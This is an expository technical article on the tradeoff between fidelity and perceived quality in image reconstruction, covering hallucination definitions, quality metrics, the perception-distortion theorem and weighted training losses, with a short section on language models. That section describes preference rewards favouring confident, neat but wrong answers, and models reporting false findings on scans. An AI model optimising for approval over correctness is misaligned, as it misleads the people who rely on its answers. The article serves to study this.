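# Keeping fidelity while optimising for perceived quality: constraints, uncertainty displays and verifiable rewards

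## Fidelity, perceived quality and hallucination

Fidelity is how closely an output matches the true signal or the facts. Perceived quality is how good the output looks to a person, or to a learned score that approximates human judgement. Users want both from software that sharpens a phone photograph, builds a medical scan from a short acquisition or answers a question in fluent prose. The two often improve together, since a badly damaged output tends to be both ugly and wrong. They diverge when the input lacks information and the system fills the gap with convincing detail. A system that learns to produce what looks good can then invent false details. Remedies range from extra terms in the training objective to labels on the finished output.

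Those remedies are easiest to study in image reconstruction, because researchers can degrade a known picture, reconstruct it and compare the result with the original. They call the difference between the two *distortion*, the opposite of fidelity. Someone who asks a language model an open question seldom has a reference answer to compare with.

### An inverse problem with two pixels

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown signal $x$ from an indirect or damaged measurement $y$. The usual model is

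$$y = A(x) + n,$$

where $n$ is noise and $A$ is the *forward operator*, the known process that turns the true signal into the measurement. A lens that blurs is a forward operator, and so is an MRI scan that skips part of the data to save time. Operators like these discard information, so many different signals can fit one measurement.

Take an image of just two pixels. The world contains only two such images, (2, 8) and (8, 2), and they occur equally often. The camera records the average of the two pixels, without noise:

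$$A(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}.$$

Either image gives a reading of 5. Say the true image was (2, 8). A reconstruction system receives only the 5, and it might return any of three outputs:

- (5, 5), which is blurred: the contrast between the pixels has gone.
- (2, 8), which is sharp and right.
- (8, 2), which is sharp and wrong.

*Hallucination Score* (2025) describes how such outputs arise in super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image. A network that minimises pixel error averages the possible answers, so if a pair of pixels could be (2, 8) or (8, 2), it outputs (5, 5). A generative model picks one answer, which keeps the result sharp, but it can pick the wrong one.

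The *null space* of a forward operator consists of the changes to a signal that leave its measurement unchanged. Raise the left pixel by any amount $t$, lower the right pixel by the same amount, and the camera still reads 5, so the null space here is every change of the form $(t, -t)$. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this idea to split any signal into a part that the measurement determines and a part that is invisible to the imaging system. For the true image and its mirror image the split is

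$$(2, 8) = (5, 5) + (-3, 3), \qquad (8, 2) = (5, 5) + (3, -3).$$

The camera fixes the (5, 5). Whatever a system adds to that comes from its assumptions about what images are like.

Real instruments rarely divide changes so cleanly into visible and invisible ones. Suppose a second sensor recorded one thousandth of the difference between the pixels, with noise of about 0.1. The two images would give readings of −0.006 and +0.006, too close to tell apart through the noise. Every change to the pixels would now affect at least one reading, but the extra reading would be almost useless. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a generalised null space, which also includes directions that the instrument records too weakly for a stable estimate.

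The assumptions about what images are like form the *prior*, a probability for each signal before any measurement. Bayes' rule combines the prior $p(x)$ with the measurement to give the *posterior*:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

Both images always produce a reading of 5, so the measurement leaves the probability of each at one half. A *posterior sample* is one draw from this distribution, so it is (2, 8) half the time and (8, 2) the other half. The posterior mean is (5, 5), but this can never be a posterior sample because no such image exists in this example. The prior alone determines the null-space component, because the measurement does not constrain it. If a network's training set contained nine copies of (8, 2) for every (2, 8), and the network sampled faithfully from the distribution it had learned, it would turn a reading of 5 into (8, 2) nine times in ten, whatever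 the true image was.

### What the quality scores measure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, sort automatic quality scores by the input they need. Full-reference metrics compare the output with the true image, while no-reference metrics use only the output. Of the four scores that matter most below, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference and MUSIQ is no-reference.

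PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, restates the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale. With $M$ as the largest possible pixel value,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

in decibels, and higher is better. It is cheap and has a clear physical meaning, but it treats every pixel error alike. SSIM, the structural similarity index that Wang and colleagues introduced, compares small windows of the two images in three respects: mean brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast have been taken out. In its common form, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ and two small constants that keep the fraction stable,

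$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{(2\mu_x \mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}.$$

A score of 1 means the two windows are identical. Two pixels make a poor window, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. In the table, the true window is (2, 8) and pixel values can range from 0 to 10.

| Output | Average | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
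|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), blurred | 5 | 9 | 10.5 dB | about 0 |
| (2, 8), sharp and right | 5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| (8, 2), sharp and wrong | 5 | 36 | 4.4 dB | about −1 |

Both metrics rank the sharp, wrong image last, below the blurred one, but they disagree on real photographs. Wang and colleagues altered a picture of a boat in five ways and adjusted each version to an MSE of about 210. The versions looked very different in quality. SSIM was 0.99 for the version with a shift in overall brightness and about 0.70 for the blurred and heavily compressed versions, which had permanently lost structure.

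LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, moves the comparison out of pixel space. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass the truth and the output through a neural network built for another task, such as classifying photographs, and measure how far apart the network's internal activations lie:

$$d(x, \hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left( f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - f^{\,l}_{hw}(\hat{x}) \right) \right\|_2^2 .$$

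Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalised activation of layer $l$ at position $(h, w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the distance to human judgements. A lower distance is better. They wanted a measure that accounts for blur, which greatly changes how an image looks but adds little squared error.

Zhang and colleagues showed people an original patch and two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Squared error matched the human answers 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while three off-the-shelf classification networks matched them 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before any fitting. The networks therefore closed a third to a half of the gap between the two simpler measures and human agreement. The patches were only 64 pixels wide, to keep the judgements to low-level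 appearance, so the result is weak evidence of how LPIPS treats a change of meaning, such as a different letter on a road sign.

*MUSIQ* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scores images without a reference. It trains a transformer network to take a single image at full resolution and predict its mean opinion score, the average of the ratings that people gave it. This kind of score can be used when no true image is available, which is most of the time outside the laboratory. However, it cannot detect whether an image is false, because it is computed without the true image. It gives (8, 2) the same number whether the true image was (8, 2) or (2, 8).

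*Hallucination Score* used GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, to rate enlarged images from 1 (severe false content) to 5 (little or none) by comparing them with the small input and the true image. Bicubic enlargement, which interpolates without adding detail, scored only 19.86 on MUSIQ but 4.67 on the hallucination scale. SeeSR, a generative model, scored 68.67 on MUSIQ but only 2.99 for hallucination. A machine rater alone is weak evidence, but in a check against 11 people on 276 images, its ratings differed from the human average about as much as an individual person's did. Across individual images from four models, the correlation between MUSIQ and the hallucination rating was only −0.23, so an image's MUSIQ score is a poor guide to how much false content it contains.

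### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is content in an output that looks realistic and meaningful but is false or unsupported by the input. Researchers define the term differently. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine imaging, found that some count only structures that the software adds, while others also count structures that it erases. Some require the false content to look real, while others include dream-like nonsense. Xia and colleagues define hallucinations narrowly, as added abnormalities or artefacts that look plausible but prove false against a reference scan. They class a lesion that the software erases as a general error, though it could harm a patient just as much. In one of their examples, a network translated a brain MRI into a PET image that falsely showed raised glucose uptake in a region where this could lead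 a doctor to misdiagnose Alzheimer's disease.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a new sampler, gives a definition that fits inverse problems more closely. To count as a hallucination, content must be introduced or amplified by the reconstruction procedure, look like meaningful structure rather than random noise, and be unfaithful to the true image. In the two-pixel camera example, this definition excludes three kinds of error. The output (5, 5) is blur, since it loses detail and adds none. An output of (2.1, 7.8) contains a little noise. If the camera were out of adjustment and read 6, a system might return (3, 9), an error that comes from the instrument, not the prior. Bhadra and colleagues make the same distinction, so they warn that a simple map of the differences between output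 and truth cannot isolate hallucinations.

Jin and colleagues then distinguish two types. *Type I* hallucinations are visibly implausible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the output alone. An output of (−20, 30) would be one: its average is 5, as it should be, but nobody who knew this small world would believe it. *Type II* hallucinations are plausible details that the measurement does not support, and (8, 2) is the pure case. Only a comparison with the truth exposes it. (Type I strains the word "realistic", and the DREAM definition would leave most of it out.)

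Viewers sometimes need the original image to notice false details in a reconstruction. Three readers compared two methods for reconstructing 1,000 blurred photographs of faces. Without the originals, a majority preferred the first method on 7 images and the second on 6, with no clear preference on the remaining 987. With the originals beside the outputs, a majority preferred the first on 25 and the second on 4. The other 971 images still produced no clear preference, so the test doesn't show that most outputs contain false details.

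Comparing outputs with the truth catches false details but misses lucky guesses. If the system returns (2, 8) and the truth is (2, 8), the comparison finds no error. Yet the measurement supported that detail no better than the opposite one, and the same procedure would have had a 50% chance of failing on the next image.

### The same problem in language models

Xia and colleagues report that language researchers separate factual hallucinations, which contradict what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the source text. Models that read scans and write reports connect language research with imaging research. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines their characteristic failure as output that is "clinically coherent but factually incorrect". It cites GPT-4V reporting fluid around the lungs on normal chest radiographs,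 which is a Type II hallucination in written form.

The choice between perceived quality and fidelity also arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A *preference reward* is a proxy for approval and comes from a model fitted to people's judgements of which output is better. A *verifiable reward* is a proxy for correctness and comes from a check such as a reference answer, a software test or a proof checker. If the question is 17 × 24, a confident, neatly laid out answer of 418 may earn a good preference reward, but it earns no verifiable reward because the correct answer is 408. Preference reward thus resembles MUSIQ, and verifiable reward resembles a metric with access to the truth. The likeness is loose, because a person judging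 two answers can look up the facts, and a model fitted to those judgements may learn some of what they found.

The remedies act at different stages. A fidelity term in the training objective adds a penalty for distance from the truth to the penalty for poor appearance. A data-consistency layer corrects the output until applying the forward operator to it reproduces the measurement. An uncertainty map marks the places where many posterior samples differ. A display with a coverage guarantee uses cases with known answers to set its ranges, so that a stated share of the ranges contain the truth. Labels on generated content show the viewer which images, or parts of images, came from a model. Verifiable rewards replace judgements of what looks better with checks of correctness, where such checks exist. For questions without a simple checker, a factuality reward scores an answer's claims against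 evidence, and credit for abstention makes "I don't know" score higher than a false answer.

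## Why perceived quality and fidelity conflict

With the two-pixel camera, a system must choose between the blurred (5, 5), which keeps the expected error low, and a sharp guess, which looks real but may be wrong. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that this kind of conflict is general, and that no choice of error measure reliably avoids it once a measurement loses information.

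### The perception-distortion theorem

The theorem concerns a chain of three random quantities. Nature draws a true signal $X$ from a distribution $p_X$, an instrument turns it into a measurement $Y$, and a restoration system turns $Y$ into an output $\hat{X}$, possibly with some randomness of its own. The premises are:

- The system receives only $Y$. Once $Y$ is known, $\hat{X}$ carries no further information about $X$.
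- The measurement loses information, so no system can recover $X$ without error.
- Distortion is the average of an error measure $\Delta(X, \hat{X})$ over all signals, measurements and outputs. The measure can be squared error, a version of SSIM or a distance between network features, as long as it is never negative and is zero when the output equals the truth.
- Perceptual quality is a distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the distribution of real signals and the distribution of outputs. Lower is better, and zero means that the two distributions are identical.

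The definition of perceptual quality comes from tests in which people guess whether an image is real. Suppose an observer sees a real signal or an output with equal probability, and knows both distributions perfectly. The best possible success rate is

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}),$$

where the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distributions match, even this observer can do no better than toss a coin.

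Blau and Michaeli then ask for the best perceptual quality that any system can reach within an error budget $D$:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D.$$

This function never rises as $D$ grows, because a larger budget allows every system that a smaller one does. It is also convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation and most other common choices are. Suppose a system runs either the best system for a budget $D_1$ or the best for a budget $D_2$, with equal probability. Its average error is at most the average of the two budgets. Its output distribution is a mixture of the other two, so the convexity of $d$ keeps its distance from $p_X$ at or below the average of theirs. The best system for the average budget does at least as well, so the curve never rises above the straight line between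 two of its points.

In the two-pixel world, a system that always returns (5, 5) has a mean squared error of 9 and a total variation distance of 1, since the observer can always tell its output from a real image. A system that picks one of the two valid images at random has an average error of 18 and a distance of 0. Choosing between these systems by coin toss gives an average error of 13.5 and a distance of 0.5. No system can do better than such mixtures here, because any valid image has an average error of 18 and any other output has an average error of at least 9. The curve is therefore the line $P(D) = 2 - D/9$ from an error of $D = 9$ to $D = 18$.

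A conflict requires more than a curve that never rises, since a curve that is zero everywhere also never rises. The lowest-error system must also fail to match the distribution of real signals. Blau and Michaeli prove that an error measure cannot dependably prevent this. If the lowest-error system is unique, a measure that happens to preserve the distribution in one setting stops doing so after some arbitrarily small change to that setting. If several systems share the lowest error, at least one of them has the wrong output distribution. A convex curve that starts above zero and later reaches zero must keep falling until it gets there.

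Blur is only one form of the mismatch. An error measure that counts every wrong answer as 1 is minimised by choosing the single most probable image, not by averaging several. Blau and Michaeli applied this measure to noisy pictures made of 100 small tiles, each drawn from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. A tile was blank with probability 1/11, while any particular digit image had a probability of 1/59,400. As the noise grew, the most probable answer was increasingly often a blank. Each blank tile was a legitimate image, but the restored pictures contained far too many.

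They also compared 16 super-resolution methods that enlarge photographs fourfold. They measured perceptual quality with NIQE, a no-reference score of how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, and distortion with six different measures. On all six, no method combined low distortion with a good NIQE score, and among the methods closest to that combination, those with lower distortion had worse NIQE scores. The pattern matches the theorem's prediction, but NIQE is only a stand-in for $d$, and results from 16 methods cannot prove that no method could achieve both.

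### The exact curve for squared error

The theorem gives the general shape of the curve, but not its formula. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the formula for squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$. To compute this distance, pair draws from the two distributions so that the mean squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, then take the square root. They turn the question round and ask for the smallest distortion at a given perceptual distance $P$:

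$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max\{P^* - P,\ 0\}\right)^2.$$

Here $D^*$ is the error of the posterior mean $X^*$, the lowest error any system can achieve, and $P^*$ is the distance from the distribution of $X^*$ to that of the real signals.

The proof begins by splitting the error. Since $\hat{X}$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|X - \hat{X}\|^2 = D^* + \mathbb{E}\|X^* - \hat{X}\|^2.$$

Nothing can reduce $D^*$. The rest is the cost of moving away from the posterior mean, so the best system moves just far enough to bring its distribution within $P$ of the real one. The full journey has length $P^*$, which leaves a distance of $P^* - P$ to cover, and squared error charges the square of it. A plain weighted average reaches every point on the curve:

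$$\hat{X}_P = w\,X^* + (1 - w)\,\hat{X}_0, \qquad w = P/P^*,$$

where $\hat{X}_0$ has the lowest error among the systems that match $p_X$ exactly. The first steps away from the posterior mean are cheap. Halving the perceptual distance uses up only a quarter of the extra error that a perfect match would cost.

For the two-pixel camera, with everything averaged over the pixels, $D^* = 9$ and $P^* = 3$. The halfway system returns (3.5, 6.5) or (6.5, 3.5), images with half the true contrast, and its error is 11.25. These outputs score better than (5, 5) on the Wasserstein distance because they are closer to real images, but no better on total variation, because an observer who knows which images are possible would reject them just as quickly. The added error needed for better perceptual quality therefore depends on how that quality is measured, and which distance best fits human perception is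 still an open question.

### Matching all signals or matching each measurement

A one-dimensional Gaussian example separates two kinds of match that are easy to confuse. Let the signal be $X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and the measurement $Y = X + W$, where the noise $W$ also has variance 1. Given a reading $y$, the possible signals follow a normal distribution with mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. A system that multiplies the reading by a constant $a$ has an expected squared error of

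$$1 + 2a^2 - 2a.$$

The error is smallest at $a = 1/2$, the posterior mean, where it equals 0.5. These outputs have a variance of only 0.5, so they tend to be closer to zero than real signals. Setting $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$ raises the variance to 1 and makes their distribution match that of the real signals exactly, but the error rises to $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$. The formula of Freirich and colleagues gives the same figure: $P^* = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.293$, and adding its square, about 0.086, to the minimum error of 0.5 gives 0.586.

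A posterior sample has the same overall distribution, but it is made by adding fresh noise of variance 1/2 to the posterior mean, so its error is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$.

| Output | Expected squared error | Matches real signals overall | Matches the possible signals for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, $Y/2$ | 0.5 | no | no |
| Rescaled mean, $Y/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.586 | yes | no |
| Posterior sample | 1.0 | yes | yes |
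| Random draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ that ignores $Y$ | 2.0 | yes | no |

The signals that could have produced a reading of 2 centre on 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The rescaled system returns 1.41 every time, an exaggerated value with no spread. Someone who saw the outputs and real signals without their readings could not tell them apart, but the readings would reveal the difference because every reading of 2 would come with the same output.

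Blau and Michaeli prove that a posterior sample always has exactly twice the minimum squared error, so perfect perceptual quality in the overall sense never requires more than that. Freirich and colleagues show that posterior sampling matches the overall distribution with the least possible squared error when the measurement determines one part of the signal perfectly and reveals nothing about the rest. The two-pixel camera meets this condition because it determines the average and reveals nothing about the difference. Most real instruments don't, so posterior sampling usually adds unnecessary error when the only goal is to match the overall distribution.

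### Uncertainty in the outputs

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, require a match for each measurement and ask how much uncertainty must come with it. They measure uncertainty by *entropy power*. For a random vector $Z$ in $d$ dimensions with differential entropy $h(Z)$,

$$N(Z) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(Z)/d}.$$

The entropy power of a single Gaussian variable is its variance. For a Gaussian vector, it is the geometric mean of the variances along the vector's principal directions. The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is $N(X|Y)$, the signal's entropy power once the measurement is known. It is 0.5 in the Gaussian example.

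The uncertainty-perception function is the smallest entropy power of the error at a given conditional perceptual distance:

$$U(P) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} N(\hat{X} - X \mid Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_v(X, \hat{X} \mid Y) \le P.$$

The constraint compares outputs with possible signals separately for each measurement and averages the results. When $D_v$ is the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, a relative of the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, Cohen and colleagues prove that

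$$\eta(P)\, N(X|Y) \;\le\; U(P) \;\le\; \eta(P)\, N(X_G|Y), \qquad \eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d} - 1\right)^2 - 1},$$

where $X_G$ is a Gaussian variable with the same covariance as $X$. The factor $\eta$ equals 2 at $P = 0$ and sinks towards 1 as $P$ grows.

The factor of two arises because, at $P = 0$, the output is itself a draw from the posterior, independent of the true signal given the measurement. The error is then the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. The entropy power of a sum or difference of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers (the entropy power inequality), so the error's entropy power is at least $2N(X|Y)$. The bound is exact in the Gaussian example, where the uncertainty rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

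The trade-off looks harsher with more dimensions. At $P = 1$, the factor $\eta$ is about 1.04 for one dimension and 1.75 for a hundred. This is partly because the divergence adds up over independent dimensions, so a total of 1 spread over a hundred pixels means each pixel is already close to a perfect match.

Cohen and colleagues present high uncertainty as a sign of hallucination, but entropy power measures only how widely the error spreads and ignores any constant offset. A system without randomness always has the minimum uncertainty, because its output is fixed for a given reading and all the spread comes from the signal. $Y/2$, $Y/\sqrt{2}$ and a useless system that outputs 1,000 for every reading therefore all have the same uncertainty, 0.5. Since $Y/\sqrt{2}$ also matches the overall distribution, the doubling of uncertainty depends on the stricter, conditional definition of quality.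 The geometric mean is also a problem when a noise-free measurement fixes even one direction of the signal exactly, because the inherent uncertainty is then zero, and so is twice that value. The two-pixel camera fixes the average in this way, yet half of its posterior samples are wrong.

In their experiments on super-resolution and inpainting (filling in missing regions), no method combined low uncertainty with high perceptual scores, and methods with higher uncertainty generally had higher distortion. Because entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, they measured uncertainty with an upper bound on entropy, the geometric mean of the singular values of the error covariance. Mean squared error is, apart from any constant bias, the arithmetic mean of the same values. Uncertainty and distortion are therefore partly linked by how they are measured, so the trade-off between uncertainty and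 perceptual quality is the more informative finding.

### Viewers, single images and imperfect methods

In these theorems, perceptual quality measures how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of real images, whereas perceived quality is how good people think the outputs look. If the two-pixel system returned (8, 2) for every reading, each output would look flawless on its own, but the distribution would be wrong because (2, 8) would never appear, and the ideal observer would be right 75% of the time. A high opinion score therefore doesn't prove that the distributions match. A system that did match the distribution of real photographs would have to produce dull and badly lit ones as often as photographers do, and viewers might well prefer something prettier, so the theorems can't determine what people like.

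These results describe averages, so they do not imply that any particular sharp image is false. A posterior sample from the two-pixel camera is exactly right half the time. The conflict also shrinks as the measurement improves. In the Gaussian example, rescaling the outputs to match the real signals raises the error above its lowest possible value by 52% at a noise variance of 9, by 17% at 1, and by only 0.25% at 0.01, where the lowest possible error is about 0.0099. A scan can therefore be both sharp and accurate when it has plenty of data, but not reliably when it has very little.

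Only methods on the curve must trade fidelity against perceptual quality, so the theorem doesn't justify a method that does poorly on both. In the Gaussian example, returning the raw reading $Y$ gives an error of 1.0 and outputs that vary too much. Dividing $Y$ by $\sqrt{2}$ cuts the error to 0.586 and also makes the distribution match. Similarly, in Blau and Michaeli's digit experiment, a network trained on both error and appearance matched the distortion of the most-probable-image method, with far better perceptual quality.

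Freirich and colleagues tried their interpolation formula on real super-resolution networks. They took weighted averages of the outputs of EDSR, which had the lowest distortion of the 12 methods they compared, and ESRGAN, which was trained for realistic detail. This required no new training. A blend with 12% EDSR had a root mean squared error of 18.15, almost the same as the 18.09 of a version of SRGAN, an earlier network with the same aim as ESRGAN, and it had a better perceptual index. The index is a fairly crude measure of realism because it uses only the means and covariances of small image patches, which gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance.

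### Classification errors

People often restore an image in order to identify something in it, such as whether a blurred character on a number plate is an 8 or a B. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, add this purpose to the theorem. Each signal belongs to one of two classes, and a classifier $c_0$ labels the restored signal. They define the lowest error rate $\varepsilon$ that restoration can achieve under limits on both distortion and perceptual distance:

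$$C(D, P) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} \varepsilon(\hat{X} \mid c_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D, \quad d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \le P.$$

With a fixed classifier, $C$ is convex and never rises as either limit loosens. The proof again mixes two restoration systems, which works because a fixed classifier's error rate on a mixture is the average of its error rates on the parts. If the classifier may adapt to the restored signals, Liu and colleagues prove only that $C$ never rises, and they suspect that it is not convex.

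"On the Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff" concludes that distortion, perceptual distance and classification error cannot all reach their minimum together. This does not follow from monotonicity alone, which also allows the error rate to stay constant. For example, if the task is to decide which pixel of the two-pixel camera was brighter, the error rate is 50% under every restoration system, so classification adds no further conflict.

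A more practical result in the same paper is that restoring a signal cannot reduce the lowest achievable classification error rate, because processing cannot add information about the class. A restored plate may show a crisp 8 where the photograph showed a smudge, but it is no better evidence of an 8 than the smudge was to a classifier that knew how the blur arose. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend classifying the degraded signal directly when the degradation is known. When it is unknown, restoration can still help a classifier trained on clean images, and they suggest including the classification error in the restoration objective.

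### Moving along the curve at test time

A weighted training loss chooses one balance between error and appearance in advance. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, built a single model whose user can change the balance after training. It is based on a flow, which turns noise into an image between time 0 and time 1 by following a velocity that a network supplies. A *flow map* network predicts the average velocity $v(x, s, t)$ over a whole interval from $s$ to $t$, so it can cover the distance in a few long steps. They turn this average into a denoiser:

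$$D_{s,t}(x) = x + (1 - s)\, v(x, s, t).$$

The noise level of the input sets $s$. The user chooses $t$, called the lookahead, from $s$ to 1. At $t = s$, the velocity points toward the average of all the clean images that could have produced the input, and the denoiser returns this average, the posterior mean. At $t = 1$, the denoiser follows the flow to its end, where the outputs have the distribution of real images.

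Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this denoiser traces the optimal curve exactly when the signals are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The earlier Gaussian example corresponds to $s = 0.5$. A lookahead of 0.5 returns $Y/2$, a lookahead of 0.75 returns about $0.618\,Y$, with an error of 0.528, and a lookahead of 1 returns $Y/\sqrt{2}$. This last output is the rescaled mean rather than a posterior sample, so increasing the lookahead moves the outputs towards a match with real signals overall. Other methods adjust the noise that a sampler injects, which Zilberstein and colleagues describe as moving towards a match for each measurement.

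For natural images the evidence is experimental. On noisy photographs of faces, raising the lookahead steadily increased the error and lowered FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images. The range was narrow at low noise and wide at high noise, as the theory predicts. For other tasks, the method alternated the denoiser with steps that bring the image closer to agreement with the measurement, and no proof of optimality is given for this arrangement. On animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, raising the lookahead from its lowest to its highest setting reduced PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB and improved FID from 13.49 to 9.11. On motion-blurred human faces, the same change lowered PSNR only from 29.79 to 29.42 dB and FID only from 53.65 to 52.61. These figures come from 100 samples each, a small number for FID.

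The flexibility requires more training, about 10 days on eight A100 processors compared with 4 for an ordinary flow model. On super-resolution and Gaussian deblurring, some competing methods had better perceptual scores than the top setting. When the missing pixels formed one large square, the curve was not monotonic near the top of the range. Zilberstein and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the null space, which in that task is a single connected region with no measured pixels inside it.

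## Adding a fidelity term to the training objective

Few restoration networks let the user change the balance between error and appearance after training. Their designers usually fix it beforehand, by adding two penalties together:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}}(x, \hat{x}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{quality}}(\hat{x}).$$

The fidelity loss compares the output with the true image. The quality loss penalises outputs that look unreal, usually by using a second network. At $\lambda = 0$ the restoration network is trained only to minimise error, and as $\lambda$ grows its outputs look better but contain more error. The designer also has to choose what the fidelity loss compares, which can matter more than the size of $\lambda$. It could compare pixels, the internal features of some other network, or something closer to the meaning of the scene.

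### What the weight controls

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the error can rise in exchange for one unit of better appearance. In the two-pixel camera example, with squared error as the fidelity loss and total variation distance as the quality loss, the blurred (5, 5) has a total loss of $9 + \lambda$, and a random choice between the two valid images has a total of 18. The blur therefore has the lower total at $\lambda = 8$ (17 against 18), and the random choice has the lower total at $\lambda = 10$ (18 against 19). As $\lambda$ passes 9, the error of the best solution jumps from 9 to 18. No weight singles out an error in between, because at $\lambda = 9$ every mixture of the two has the same total loss. A designer who wanted an error of at most 13.5 would have to impose that limit directly.

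The jump occurs because the optimal curve is a straight line under total variation. Under the Wasserstein distance the curve bends, and the total is

$$9 + (3 - P)^2 + \lambda P,$$

which is lowest at $P = 3 - \lambda/2$ for weights up to 6. A weight of 3 then gives images with half the true contrast and an error of 11.25, while a weight of 6 gives full contrast and an error of 18. Here the weight does select intermediate points, but the designer can only predict the resulting error by knowing the curve, and nobody knows the curve for photographs. In practice people train with several weights and look at the results.

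Weighting the fidelity term doesn't protect individual images either, because the network minimises an average over its training set. More convincing grass on a thousand lawns can make up for a wrong digit on one house number.

Some researchers instead set a limit on either error or realism. The PIRM challenge, a 2018 super-resolution contest, used thresholds on root mean squared error to divide the entries into three regions, and the entry with the best perceptual score won each region. Cohen, Achituve and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Image Restoration via Latent Consistency Flow Matching*, constrain realism. They seek the smallest squared error among systems whose outputs match the distribution of real images exactly. Their method first estimates the posterior mean in a compressed representation and then moves that estimate towards the real images. A trained network meets the realism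 condition only approximately, and the condition does not limit the error of any individual output.

### From SRGAN to reward fine-tuning

The weighted sum became a standard recipe for sharp super-resolution with SRGAN. Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained the restoration network against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell restored images from real photographs. Their loss was

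$$L = L_{\text{content}} + 10^{-3} \left( -\log D(\hat{x}) \right),$$

where $D(\hat{x})$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a real photograph. For the content loss they used either pixel error or the squared distance between features of VGG, a network trained to classify photographs. They preferred VGG features because these change less when pixels change in ways that hardly affect the look of an image.

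A weight of $10^{-3}$ means little by itself. Ledig and colleagues divided the VGG features by 12.75, which multiplied the feature loss by about 0.006, to make it comparable in size to the pixel error. Without that rescaling, the same weight would have produced a very different balance between the loss terms.

*ESRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) used three terms: a VGG feature distance with weight 1, an adversarial loss with weight 0.005 and the mean absolute pixel error with weight 0.01. It took the features from before the VGG network's activation step because that step sets many values to zero. For a picture of a baboon, only about 11% of the features in a deep layer were still nonzero after activation, which left little for the loss to compare and let the brightness drift.

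Each new set of weights requires more training. To avoid this, they trained one network for low pixel error, fine-tuned a copy with the adversarial loss and averaged the parameters of the two:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{PSNR}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{GAN}}.$$

Changing $\alpha$ moves the result smoothly from soft to sharp. They found that averaging the output images instead made them either too blurry or too noisy, although Freirich and colleagues had good theoretical reasons for averaging outputs. The theory measures squared error and distance between distributions, whereas the complaint about noise came from looking at the pictures.

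Most newer super-resolution models start from large diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small denoising steps. Researchers often fine-tune these models to maximise a reward, so a fidelity term that measures similarity to the true image is added rather than subtracted. *Bird-SR* (2026) describes several ways to do this fine-tuning. AlignProp and similar methods pass the gradient of the reward back through the denoising steps, which requires a differentiable reward. DDPO treats the denoising steps as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning, while Diffusion-DPO learns from pairs of images in which one is preferred to the other.

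### Pixels, features or meaning

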